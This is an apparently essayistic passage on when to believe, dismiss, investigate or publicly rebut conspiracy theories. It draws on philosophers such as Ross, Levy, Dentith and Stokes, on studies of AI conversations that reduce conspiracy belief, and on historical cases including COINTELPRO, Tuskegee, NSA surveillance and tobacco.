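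Natural ability has a similar limit. A meta-analysis found that people with greater cognitive ability tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories, but that may be because psychologists mostly ask about implausible ones. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* describes two German studies that included plausible theories too. In one, participants judged invented theories, three of which other people had rated plausible and three implausible. Those who did better on a test of analytic thinking were less likely to believe the implausible theories, but no more or less likely to believe the plausible ones.

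In the other study, the researchers gave participants evidence that supported either a conspiracy theory or an ordinary explanation of the same event. People with a more rational thinking style were less likely to believe the conspiracy theory when the evidence supported the ordinary explanation. When the evidence supported the conspiracy theory, thinking style made no detectable difference. In these studies, better thinkers made fewer false positives but were not noticeably better at accepting theories supported by evidence. The studies measured existing differences between people, so they do not show that training people to think analytically would have the same effect.

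### Rejecting a theory without refuting it

Most people who know that the Earth is round would probably lose an argument about it with a committed flat-earther. *Conspiracy Theorists Aren’t Ignorant. They’re Bad At Epistemology* describes a man who often came to a university campus to argue that the Earth is flat. Few students could have answered his argument about eclipses. The students were still right to reject his view, because the leading scientific journals are very unlikely to have all missed a serious flaw in the standard account of eclipses.

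Ross develops this idea in *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand*, which argues that a layperson who knows that a theory conflicts with a reliable source can reasonably reject it, even if she cannot answer the arguments for it. He does not claim that everyone else must reject it.

It is usually unreasonable to ignore an objection one cannot answer. In one of Ross's examples, a detective thinks Jones is guilty because Jones's fingerprints were at the crime scene. The detective's partner replies that Jones was the victim's friend, has a decent alibi and had no apparent motive. If the detective has no answer and stays just as confident, he is being dogmatic. But people who cannot solve Zeno's paradoxes, ancient puzzles that seem to show that motion is impossible, should still believe that things move.

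How much a person should learn from failing to answer an argument depends on how likely they were to find an answer if there was one. Suppose an expert can answer 90 per cent of arguments for false theories in her field, but only 20 per cent of arguments for true ones. She then fails 80 per cent of the time when the theory is true and 10 per cent when it is false, so her failure has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 10, or 8, in favour of the theory. A layperson might be able to answer 5 per cent of arguments for false theories and 2 per cent of arguments for true ones. His failure has a ratio of 98 divided by 95, or about 1.03, so it should hardly change his mind.

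Ross applies this to four kinds of evidence that believers offer.

**Some material needs vetting**, including documents, recordings and supposed eyewitnesses. Ross imagines a video of Anthony Fauci, who helped lead the US response to Covid, discussing how to fake the pandemic. If genuine, it would prove that the pandemic was faked. But people can make convincing fakes, and the layperson already has reliable testimony that the pandemic was real. If a stranger posted the video, she can reasonably assume it is fake. She should take it seriously if a credible news organisation does, though she would then be relying on the organisation's judgement rather than on what she saw in the video.

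Ross says that checking whether anyone has discredited the video is a good habit, but that she need not suspend judgement until she has checked. That seems right about belief, but a two-minute search may still be worthwhile, since some unvetted claims are true, such as the one about the blacked-out word in the Epstein files.

**Scientific claims.** Some people argue that the Twin Towers fell too fast for fire to be the cause. A layperson cannot assess the physics, but she can know that scientists with the relevant expertise support a different explanation. Experts are in the same position outside their own field, as when a structural engineer reads about Kennedy's autopsy.

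**Anomalies.** These are odd facts of the kind Keeley called errant data. One is that investors sold an unusually large amount of airline stock shortly before the 9/11 attacks. Ross accepts that such a fact, taken alone, can make a conspiracy more probable. But the layperson also knows that she lacks the background to tell whether the evidence as a whole supports the theory. Call the theory c, the anomaly a and her lack of background knowledge e. Ross's claim is that:

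P(c given a and e) ≈ P(c given e)

In other words, the anomaly should barely affect her belief. This is plausible if she cannot tell how often such oddities turn up by chance. It is less convincing for an anomaly that experts have not yet considered. Ross replies that scientists do not abandon a well-supported theory whenever they get a puzzling result, and that laypeople can be equally patient.

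Laypeople can understand evidence about who benefits from an event, but Ross thinks it is weak. When a rich parent dies, the children usually benefit, and nobody takes that alone as a sign of murder. It would be different if the parent had warned that the children were planning to kill them.

### Where Ross's argument stops

Ross accepts that some evidence would be serious enough to change a layperson's mind, and gives four examples: a new consensus among forensic pathologists that a lone gunman could not have killed Kennedy, a credible news report that a federal agency planned the Oklahoma City bombing, an authenticated recording of George W. Bush helping to plan 9/11, and vetted documents showing that someone released the Covid virus on purpose. In each case an expert or a journalist has already done the checking, so a layperson who follows Ross will make much the same mistakes as her sources.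 She will probably still do better than if she searched for herself, provided the sources are good. Ross builds this condition into his definition, since he discusses only theories that conflict with a reliable source.

The argument also does not apply to people with direct knowledge. The clerk who helped to hide the builder's payments knows what she did, even if she knows nothing about auditing. Martha Mitchell was in a similar position.

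It also doesn't allow investigators to close a case. Ross agrees that a society has to watch for conspiracies, and says laypeople can leave this to experts, journalists and the police. A resident can reject the rumour about the builder because the auditors found nothing wrong, but looking into such rumours is part of the council lawyer's job.

### What to do with a convincing argument

Scott Alexander gives similar advice to young people who are new to the internet. To a first approximation, they should trust experts over their own judgement and, if people are trying to confuse them about who the experts are, trust prestigious people and large institutions. He knows that these sources are sometimes wrong, but people nearly always present conspiracy theories as the exception. He also warns readers that never having been tempted by a conspiracy theory doesn't make them immune, because the ones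 they have seen may have been aimed at somebody else.

Even finding out what experts think takes some care. Alexander describes a newspaper article that reported that only 36 per cent of economists supported school vouchers, and implied that most opposed them. In the survey, only 19 per cent were opposed, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

Alexander recommends that anyone tempted by a theory separate the inside view, on which the evidence may seem overwhelming, from the outside view, on which the theory may look like many others that turned out to be false. The outside view is close to the prior, and it also gives a reason to distrust feeling convinced. Suppose a reader would feel certain of every true theory, but also of 1 false theory in 20. Her certainty is then no stronger as evidence than the clerk's testimony, so if the prior is 1 per cent, a theory she feels certain of is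 still probably false.

She does not have to settle the conflict at once. Alexander says it is fine to leave a puzzle unresolved while looking for the strongest evidence against the theory. She should also consider whether the theory could be false even if its critics are unpleasant and their usual arguments are bad.

Alexander learned this from experience. As a teenager he believed the writer Graham Hancock's theory of a lost civilisation like Atlantis, and he learned to scuba dive to see its supposed underwater pyramids. He found the structures, just as Hancock had said. But the dive was a poor check. Natural rock formations can look very artificial, so he would have seen much the same thing if the theory were false. He understood this only after studying some geology. He also noticed that books about Atlantis disagreed about where it was and when it sank. By his account, all this took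 him five years.

Alexander calls a more drastic response "epistemic learned helplessness". In some subjects, a clever book would convince him, then a rebuttal, then a reply to the rebuttal. If true and false arguments convince a person equally often, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he is better off keeping his original view. Similarly, when no expert is available, a reader commenting on *Conspiracy Theorists Aren't Ignorant. They're Bad At Epistemology* agrees that an argument sounds convincing and tells the person making it to take it up with the mainstream.

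This policy also stops good arguments from persuading him, so he will accept a true conspiracy theory only after the experts do. That is a small drawback in a subject where he cannot tell good arguments from bad, but a reporter who applied the policy to every tip would never break a story.

### Discussing a theory with an AI system

If people go wrong mainly because they lack relevant facts, giving them those facts should help. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in *Science* in which an AI system argued against a conspiracy theory in conversation with people who believed it. Belief fell by a large amount, 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another, and the effect had not noticeably changed two months later.

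*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is a follow-up that examines why the conversations work. Its two experiments included 2,193 American adults, recruited online, who named a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants explained their reasons, and the AI summarised the theory in a statement. Participants then rated their confidence that the statement was true, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The average rating at the start was about 81.

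The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The usual conversation | 10.9 points |
| 1 | An AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
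| 1 | An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | The usual conversation, with a newer model | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the AI could not use evidence and reasoning. It then relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which did not persuade people much. Most people whose belief fell also said that facts and logic had persuaded them. The other differences within the first experiment could be due to chance, since it could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points.

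People who trusted the AI more changed their minds more, but those who trusted it less than average still changed theirs by nearly 11 points more than a comparison group. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. They suggest that people could persuade believers about as well if they had the same evidence ready. Few do, because nobody knows the details of every theory a believer might bring up.

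These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that believers ignore evidence, but most participants did not switch from belief to disbelief. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false thought it more likely false after the usual conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent after an unrelated one. The average rating after the usual conversation was still 66. If one person moved from 80.5 to 65.9 per cent, the odds would fall by slightly more than half, a modest response if the AI's evidence was strong. The most committed believers may also avoid online studies.

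The experiments show that people can now get relevant evidence with very little effort. A single message written for one person had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, and no human had to research the theory first. Someone who would otherwise search for a believer's favourite phrase could instead ask an AI for the evidence against the theory.

These results are weaker evidence of how reliable such a check would be. The researchers told the AI to argue against whatever theory the participant had named, so a fall in belief was an improvement only if the theory was false. An AI with the same instructions could also talk somebody out of a true suspicion. Factual arguments from AI systems persuade people on other subjects too. Costello and colleagues cite research on elections in Canada and Poland, where AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not make factual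 claims. But factual arguments can be one-sided, and someone who knows too little to answer a conspiracy theorist will often be unable to spot what an AI has left out.

Someone who wants to check a theory would have to ask the AI whether it is true, without telling it which side to take. The answer's usefulness would depend on how often the AI is wrong about false theories and how often it is wrong about true ones. Measuring how much people's belief falls is not enough to work out either rate.

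## Can the checking be left to experts, journalists and courts?

People who check conspiracy theories for themselves often do it badly, and most have other things to do. The obvious alternative is for the public to dismiss such theories and a few professionals to investigate them. This works only if the professionals do investigate and can publish what they find. Four American cases show how well or badly this can work.

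### Four conspiracies and how they came out

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes for disrupting political movements. Its targets were the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the New Left (Office of Justice Programs, 1992). Activists in the 1960s suspected that informers had joined them but had no proof, so William Davidon, a physics professor, decided to look for some. On 8 March 1971 he and seven others broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took about 1,000 documents. One memo encouraged agents to investigate activists because this would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles", according to WHYY's *After exposing FBI’s agenda against left in ’71, burglars leave the shadows*. The *Washington Post* published the documents, while the *New York Times* and others returned their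 copies to the FBI.

The programme's name took longer to come out. In March 1972 Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC News, noticed the word "COINTELPRO" on a routing slip among the stolen papers. According to Eddington's history of the case, the Justice Department stalled his request for records for nearly a year, so Stern and NBC sued. NBC broadcast his report on 6 December 1973, and according to Columbia Journalism School's *1973*, it led to congressional hearings.

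Congress had not discovered the programme on its own. At a hearing in November 1974, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *FBI Counterintelligence Programs*, the chairman said that the burglary had first drawn his subcommittee's attention to the matter. Congress's auditors were still waiting, after nearly six months, for access to the FBI's records. The Senate's Church Committee later reported, in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), that Congress had seldom asked how intelligence agencies used their money and that judges had been reluctant to deal with the few cases that reached them. It also found that many abusive operations ended only when Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

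The Tuskegee syphilis study lasted much longer. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis. Its doctors did not tell them what the study was for, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. The public is not known to have suspected anything. A doctor, Irwin Schatz, read one of the study's published papers and wrote to object in 1965, but got no reply. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained in 1966 and again in 1968. Officials convened a panel of doctors in 1969, and it let the study continue. Buxtun eventually gave his documents to a reporter he knew at the Associated Press. Her colleague Jean Heller published the story in July 1972, and the study ended within months.

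People who suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of mass surveillance in the 1990s had a better basis than many realised, because the Church Committee had reported that the agency obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was tapping some Americans' international calls without warrants, but the newspaper had held the story for about a year at the government's request. Rights groups challenged a later surveillance law, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in February 2013 because they could not show that the government was watching them. The Church Committee had noted the same difficulty in 1976, when it wrote that people cannot challenge a covert operation against them if they do not know about it.

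Four months after the Supreme Court's decision, Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave reporters many of the agency's documents. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, as it had since 2001. Snowden had chosen to contact two reporters who specialised in surveillance. Public suspicion had helped create an audience for such reporters, though it had not produced the proof itself.

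The tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette makers met in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking with cancer. They then funded a research committee and insisted for decades that nobody had proved the link. Doctors, campaigners and smokers' lawyers suspected that the companies knew the link was real. In 1994 newspapers published internal papers that Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied. In one, from 1963, a company lawyer called nicotine addictive. Lawsuits by state governments then forced the companies to hand over millions of pages, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public.

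| Case | Who suspected beforehand | Who obtained the proof | Years from start to proof | Did public suspicion help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COINTELPRO | Activists, mostly in general terms | Burglars, then a reporter who sued | 15 | Yes, it led to the burglary |
| Tuskegee study | A few people in medicine who had learned of it | A former health worker and a reporter | 40 | No, because there was none |
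| NSA phone records | Rights groups and reporters | A contractor with access to the files | 12 | A little, by supporting specialist reporters |
| Tobacco companies | Doctors, campaigners and lawyers | A paralegal, then the courts | About 40 | Yes, it kept the lawsuits coming |

In all four cases, the decisive evidence came from the organisation's own files or staff, not from people collecting odd facts and guessing at a motive. Official checkers had missed the problem or failed to stop it. The truth came out because there were several kinds of checker, and one could act when another would not. For example, one newspaper printed material that others had sent back, and a court ordered a government department to release papers it was withholding.

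Four famous cases cannot show how often public suspicion is right. Like the cases behind Grimes's leak rate, they are known only because somebody exposed them. A list of four false accusations, starting with well-poisoning during the Black Death, would make suspicion look much worse.

These cases also give less support to conspiracy theorists than it may seem. There was no conspiracy theory about Tuskegee for anyone to dismiss. Medical experts mostly agreed with the tobacco companies' critics from the 1960s on, so a person who rejected only what independent experts rejected could have been right about tobacco all along. If she was wrong about any of these cases, it would have been the FBI and the NSA, where hardly anyone outside the agencies could see the evidence.

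### The case for deference

In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy makes the strictest case for leaving the matter to experts. He argues that it is almost never rational for laypeople or intellectuals to accept a conspiracy theory that conflicts with what the relevant authorities say. He reasons that people can acquire many kinds of knowledge only as members of a community of inquirers. An intellectual who embraces a conspiracy theory risks cutting herself off from that community and losing the help she would need to find out whether the theory is true.

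Levy (2022) argues in *Do your own research!* that amateur research tends to undermine knowledge but can still improve understanding. He recommends exploring a subject without trying to settle the truth about it. For example, someone might read about how fire weakens steel and learn a lot about tall buildings, without taking her conclusion to settle why the Twin Towers fell.

Levy's argument is about what to believe, so a reporter can agree with it and still investigate. Before March 1971, an outsider could reasonably have declined to believe detailed claims about an FBI programme, and Davidon could just as reasonably have wanted to find out.

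Some philosophers want laypeople to defer more completely. Tsapos (2024), in *Should we worry about conspiracy theorists rejecting experts?*, discusses Linda Zagzebski's view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing. If a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, and are right in only 62.5 per cent of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats choose the more common option every time and are right in 75 per cent of cases. On this view, people would also do better if they stopped trying to outguess the better source.

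Tsapos objects that the rat sees the light for itself, whereas a layperson hears somebody's opinion and has to judge how good it is. She concludes that people should treat the opinion as evidence. The two policies usually give the same answer, because a reliable expert's opinion is strong evidence. They differ for someone who has good evidence of her own, such as the clerk who hid the builder's payments.

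In a computer simulation by Tsapos, the effect of a message depends on trust in its source. Three simulated people start out undecided and receive the same message in favour of a claim. The one with a trust level of 0.9 comes to believe it, the one at 0.5 stays undecided, and the one at 0.2 comes to believe the opposite. Under Bayes' rule, a "yes" from a source that is right only 20 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions has a likelihood ratio of 20 to 80, so it counts against the claim. An official denial can therefore strengthen belief in a theory among people who think officials usually lie.

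### Better institutions

Harris defends authorities as the best available guide to what not to believe. His solution to bad experts is to improve how people become experts. He thinks that if ordinary people investigated, for example, claims that someone used technology to switch votes in the 2020 US election, they would mostly produce more unfounded theories and some confused refutations. He says they would do better to use what power they have to get people who know the subject into positions of authority.

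This is sensible advice about voting machines, but it would not have prevented the scandals above. The Public Health Service had qualified doctors and the NSA had plenty of mathematicians, but no outsider had both the power to see the files and the freedom to describe them. Stern got his documents because a 1966 law gave the public a right to request government records and to sue for them. Improving institutions therefore means protecting sources and giving auditors access, as well as choosing better experts.

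Reform also depends on somebody having investigated already. In 1974, after the Tuskegee story, Congress required ethics boards to review research on human subjects. In 1978, after the revelations about the intelligence agencies, it created a special court to approve surveillance. Institutions set up to check on others may need checking too. The surveillance court later secretly approved the collection of Americans' phone records, and the public learned of this only from Snowden.

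### Which experts?

There may be no expert on a conspiracy theory as a whole. Tsapos distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that could be relevant. One is knowledge of a subject that the theory involves. Her example is the theory that a pandemic virus leaked from a laboratory and officials covered it up. A virologist may know whether the virus looks engineered, but not whether officials lied. Another is knowledge of one set of theories, such as a historian or journalist may have of those about Kennedy's assassination. The third is knowledge of conspiracy theories in general. Someone with it could judge how viable any of them was, but Tsapos says nobody has yet identified such people, so she thinks it is too early to say how worried we should be that conspiracy theorists reject experts.

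Dentith (2018), in *Expertise and conspiracy theories*, calls expertise in this area "improvised", because investigators have to assemble it from several fields and no institution accredits it. Laypeople can still defer to experts. A theory that needs several things to be true fails if any one of them is false, so a layperson may need only one good expert to reject it, but more to confirm it. For example, the theory that explosives brought down the Twin Towers fails if the engineers are right about how the towers fell, whatever political scientists think about motives.

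Experts can also be insincere. Dentith points out that a scientist caught lying usually loses her career, while politics has no equally dependable penalty. In another paper, Dentith argues that open records deter officials only if being caught has consequences, and mentions that the CIA inspector general's office deleted its copy of a 6,700-page report on the agency's interrogation programme. The office called the deletion a clerical error, and the consequences were slight.

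In *Rethinking conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Matthew Shields argues that dominant institutions produce the most harmful conspiracy theories, often with help from people the public regards as experts. For example, government leaders claimed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction and working with Al-Qaeda. Their intelligence analysts supported some of these claims, so a citizen who deferred to the analysts would have believed something false.

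Under the definition used here, a claim that the recognised experts accept is not a conspiracy theory. Shields's objection therefore does not change the low base rate for conspiracy theories, but it shows that the rule "doubt what the experts reject" does not stop people from believing a false accusation that the experts endorse. In the case of Iraq, it would have helped to ask which experts were independent. United Nations inspectors, who did not work for the governments that wanted the war, had searched the country in the months before the invasion and found no stockpiles.

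### Sharing the investigation

A mixed group might do better than official experts, who may be part of the problem, or amateurs, who are poor at checking. Dentith (2017), in *Conspiracy Theories and Their Investigator(s)*, proposes what the philosophers C. S. Peirce and John Dewey called a community of inquiry. Its members would share the work of investigating as equals. They might include police officers, judges, politicians, journalists, specialists from several fields and interested members of the public. Conspirators would find it harder to control such a group than a single agency, and its members could expose a colleague who was acting in bad faith.

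Dewey himself led something of the kind in 1937, when he chaired a commission on the Moscow Trials, in which Stalin's government had accused the exiled Leon Trotsky and others of plotting against it. The commission heard Trotsky's evidence in Mexico, out of the Soviet government's reach, and correctly concluded that the trials were a frame-up. The Soviet government dismissed the commission's findings as disinformation.

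Dentith adds that the group must include some members who doubt that the claim is worth investigating and some who argue that taking it seriously is dangerous. Members who disagree with the final report should publish their reasons, as judges do. Dentith would let the group work in private to avoid spreading a false accusation, provided that it eventually publishes its data and explains its methods. Dentith also thinks the group should take up an old and harmful theory, such as one about a Jewish banking plot, only if there is compelling new evidence.

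One obvious objection is that such groups already exist and have settled little. Rival communities have argued for decades about Kennedy's death. Dentith replies that many of them begin with a fixed conclusion, and that prejudice against conspiracy theories makes this worse. But Dentith concedes that blaming every failure on badly chosen members can protect the proposal from criticism. Even a good inquiry might not produce agreement, but it would be harder for opponents to dismiss the result as the work of one side.

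Tsapos questions whether open discussion leads a group to the truth. In her simulation of a well-connected network, the members' own inquiries were right only half the time. They split into opposing camps, and the group as a whole got no closer to the truth. Inquiries that are right half the time are no better than coin tosses, so no way of sharing the results could have improved them. Her result is a good warning to forums where nobody has any evidence, but we can infer little from it about a group that can question witnesses and read files.

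She also cites a more worrying finding by Kevin Zollman, who showed in 2007 that closely connected groups can be less likely to agree on the right answer than loosely connected ones. When everyone hears a misleading early result, they may all abandon the better theory before anyone has tested it properly. Loosely connected groups take longer but keep more possibilities open. This suggests that an inquiry into a conspiracy theory should have two or three teams work separately and compare notes only at the end.

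### When everyone assumes that somebody else is checking

Dentith describes the division of labour as deciding who carries the burden and who gets to be a "free rider", relying on other people's work. Free riding is harmless as long as somebody does the work. If everyone dismisses a theory because they assume others have looked into it, nobody investigates it. Dentith and Keeley note in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories* that people at first ignored many real conspiracies because they seemed to be mere conspiracy theories.

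Adding more potential checkers can make this worse. Suppose N newspapers hear the same rumour. Each would gain b if any of them checked it, and the one that checks pays c. A newspaper that stays out loses b only if all the others stay out too. If q is the chance that each one stays out, the newspapers are indifferent between checking and waiting when:

b × q^(N − 1) = c

Solving for q gives the chance that nobody checks:

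q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

If b is 10 and c is 2, the results are:

| Newspapers | Chance that nobody checks |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 20% |

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the model, the newspapers decide separately and all gain equally from a check. In practice, the newspaper that breaks a story gains most, so each has a reason to go first. The SEC's payments to whistleblowers have a similar effect. The problem is worse for dull or technical allegations that wouldn't win a reporter a prize, and in places with no local reporters.

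Free riders also misread silence. Suppose a thorough check would uncover 80 per cent of true plots of some kind, that checkers always publish what they uncover, and that they never accuse anyone falsely. If k is the chance that someone has checked, hearing nothing has a likelihood ratio of:

1 − 0.8k

If someone has certainly checked, the ratio is 0.2, and silence lowers a prior of 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the chance that anyone has checked is only one in ten, the ratio is 0.92, and the probability falls only to about 4.6 per cent. Silence about COINTELPRO in 1965 was of the second kind, because the press had no access to the files and Congress was not asking for them.

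### Signs that someone independent has looked

An outsider can often find out in a few minutes whether anyone has examined a claim properly. The questions to ask are about the investigators, so answering them takes no expertise in ballistics or auditing:

- Did they examine this allegation, or did they only repeat a denial?
- Could they see the original records and question the people involved?
- Can the accused dismiss them, fund them or stop them from publishing?
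- Would any of them have gained by finding that the allegation was true?
- Have they published their evidence, along with any dissenting opinions?
- Did separate groups reach the same conclusion from different evidence?

The panel that reviewed the Tuskegee study in 1969 had medical expertise and access to the records, but it met at the invitation of the officials who ran the study and did not report to the public. The tobacco companies funded their own research committee. In both cases, anyone who knew the body existed could have seen its lack of independence by asking who had set it up.

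By contrast, the claim that the US government arranged the 9/11 attacks does badly on these questions. The official commission could compel witnesses to testify, engineers published detailed studies of how the buildings fell, and reporters around the world would have become famous by proving the theory. The intelligence services of hostile countries, which do not answer to the US government, would also have gained from proving it.

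Independence matters more than the number of investigations, because teams that rely on the same doctored files can all miss the same plot.

Sometimes nobody has investigated a theory, so the public has no findings to defer to, only the prior and whatever evidence has already come out. Someone who knows nothing more can reasonably keep doubting the theory, but she should not say that investigators have disproved it. Anyone with original documents or first-hand knowledge, as Buxtun had, can take them to a reporter, and to another if the first is not interested.

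## Should conspiracy theories be answered in public or ignored?

A newspaper that thinks a conspiracy theory is false still has to decide whether to tell its readers so. An article might persuade some believers to give up the theory, but it might also introduce the theory to people who had never heard of it, make it look respectable, or repeat an accusation against an innocent person. A discreet investigation mostly avoids these risks, so a good reason to investigate a theory is not always a good reason to publish an article about it.

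### The argument over ivermectin

Ivermectin is a drug for parasitic worms that some doctors promoted as a treatment for Covid. Some supporters added the conspiracy theory that drug companies and officials were hiding how well it worked. Scott Alexander reviewed the studies in about 25,000 words and concluded that the drug did not work against Covid. In 2023 Chris Kavanagh, an academic who co-hosts a podcast about online gurus, mocked him on Twitter for writing the review. Alexander replied in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

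Alexander took Kavanagh to mean that even evaluating the evidence was a mistake, because doing so suggests there may be good evidence on both sides. This objection is stronger than Alexander made it sound. Few readers can check a review of dozens of medical trials, so many will remember only that a careful writer thought the question deserved 25,000 words. The review also could not give a better answer to readers who had already accepted their doctors' advice, because that advice was right.

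Alexander answered that there was evidence on both sides. About thirty studies had supported ivermectin, several countries had adopted it, and the first few meta-analyses found that it worked. Someone who had seen those studies would not believe a critic who said there was no evidence. Alexander thought the studies had gone wrong through fraud, poor methods, publication bias and perhaps worm infections among the patients, which ivermectin treats. Until somebody sets out such an explanation, he said, readers have only the promise of one.

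He was partly thinking of his own teenage belief in Atlantis. When he looked for sceptics' arguments, he found articles saying that believers were stupid or racist, that there was "literally ZERO evidence", and that no mainstream historian agreed. None of them explained the underwater structures he had dived to see. He thinks a proper explanation could have saved him five years, and that a few more insults might have made him distrust experts on other subjects too.

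This is one man's memory, and he was unusually willing to study geology to settle the question. But it suggests that a good answer could help people who have seen something puzzling and want an explanation. Alexander also thinks such reviews are good practice, because when experts are nearly unanimous, readers can work through the evidence themselves and, if they reach a different answer, find out where they went wrong.

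### Could a good rebuttal make the next theory more believable?

Kavanagh responded graciously, and Alexander apologised for his tone in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, which also quotes a commenter who put the case against the review more precisely. The commenter argued that taking a conspiracy theory seriously implies a higher prior for such theories than dismissing it does. Readers may absorb that higher prior, perhaps without noticing, and then find the next theory easier to believe.

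The effect matters most for people who are already fairly suspicious. Suppose a reader's prior for conspiracy theories is 4 per cent, and the evidence for the next one she meets has a likelihood ratio of 20. She would give that theory a 45 per cent chance of being true. If the ivermectin review had raised her prior to 6 per cent, she would end up at 56 per cent and think the theory probably true. A reader whose prior rose from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent would go from 9 to 13 per cent, and would disbelieve the theory either way.

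The review gives neither reader a good reason to raise her prior. It concluded that one more such claim was false, and Alexander says he had made up his mind about ivermectin before he started. But people may judge how plausible such theories are by how much attention they get. Nobody in the exchange offered measurements of this effect. The commenter conceded that it is harmful only if readers' priors were not too low to begin with, and that the benefits of a rebuttal might still outweigh the harm.

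Alexander's main answer was that silence could no longer keep ivermectin obscure. Prestigious journals had published favourable studies, several countries' medical guidelines recommended the drug, and US senators had praised it on television. He compared this to therapists' old worry that asking patients about suicide would plant the idea. Most studies have since found that it doesn't, he said, because depressed patients already know suicide is possible.

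The comparison works for ivermectin but not for a theory that only a few hundred people have heard of. Alexander also reports that he never saw ivermectin's supporters use his attention as an argument in their favour, though they sometimes used his mistakes. A long rebuttal with errors can therefore help the other side.

### The people a theory accuses

In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gene Rosen, who lived nearby, found six children and a bus driver at the end of his drive, took the children in and rang their parents. After he gave interviews, strangers phoned and emailed him, calling him a liar and a "crisis actor", according to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. One asked the going rate for taking part in a government hoax. UConn Today's *UConn's Amanda J. Crawford on one Sandy Hook family's 'epic fight'*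 (2026) describes the lies, threats and harassment that victims' families have also endured.

The theory more or less required somebody to accuse Rosen. If the shooting never happened, a man who says he sheltered the survivors must be lying, and he becomes part of the plot, like the investigators in Keeley's example. The essay argues that a false accusation wrongs even people who never hear of it, just as a friend's betrayal is bad even if one never finds out.

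The philosopher Patrick Stokes bases a general argument on such harms. In the chapter *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, he treats conspiracy theorising as a social practice with a history, as well as a kind of explanation. He argues that taking part in this practice and accusing people of conspiring are both morally harmful. People should therefore be reluctant even to entertain conspiracy theories, which will rule out serious investigation of a great many. Stokes calls his position "reluctant particularism" because strong enough evidence can still overcome the reluctance.

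Dentith's *In Defence of Particularism* (2016) replies to Stokes that one can theorise about a conspiracy without accusing anyone. Stokes had discussed James Tracy, a professor who thought the Sandy Hook shooting was a hoax and demanded a birth certificate to prove that one family's murdered son had ever existed. Dentith agrees that this was a serious accusation, but says Tracy could have asked, without accusing anyone, whether governments stage shootings. That is true of the general question, but the specific theory that nobody died at Sandy Hook implies that the parents are lying, whether or not anyone names them.

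In *Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists, Parts I–III* (2024), Dentith and Stokes later argued about how much people should trust each other by default. Stokes says trust always goes a little beyond the evidence. If a betrayed wife asks her husband how he could do it, "about a fifth of people do" is no answer. Dentith accepts something like this between individuals, but thinks people have trusted institutions more than those institutions deserve, so it should take less evidence to accuse someone in an institution than to accuse a friend or neighbour.

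This is a sensible distinction for a newspaper. An agency can open its files and a minister can call a press conference, while Rosen, whose phone was full of abusive messages, had only his own word to offer. But an agency's junior staff are in much the same position as Rosen, so the lower standard should apply only to the institution and its leaders.

Dentith also concedes that merely studying some claims can do harm. If researchers tested a racist theory about intelligence and found no evidence for it, its supporters could still say that experts had thought it worth checking. The commenter on Alexander's blog had a similar worry.

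Stokes's argument is a stronger objection to publicity than to investigation. An article headlined "Was Gene Rosen an actor?" would hurt Rosen even if it concluded that he was not. Ignoring the theory would not have protected him either, because his harassers already had his phone number. A newspaper could have avoided both problems by presenting the evidence that the shooting happened without naming the people believers had accused.

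### Basham's reply to Stokes

In *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, Basham argues that Stokes has revived generalism under another name. He thinks any general presumption against conspiracy theories leads people to decide what to think before they have considered the case, and that moral presumptions are no better than epistemic ones. He adds that judging each theory on its evidence has a good record of revealing conspiracies and undermining faulty theories about them. In *The Psychologists’ Conspiracy Panic*, Basham and Dentith warn that condemning conspiracy theorists has grave consequences in a democracy, which needs watchful citizens.

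Stokes can accept much of this. Woodward and Bernstein gathered evidence before they accused anyone in the White House, as a reluctant particularist would want. The disagreement is about what happens before there is much evidence. If everyone waits for someone else to gather it, plots go undetected, and Stokes's reluctance makes waiting more likely. Basham has to accept that open discussion of weak theories will produce more cases like Rosen's.

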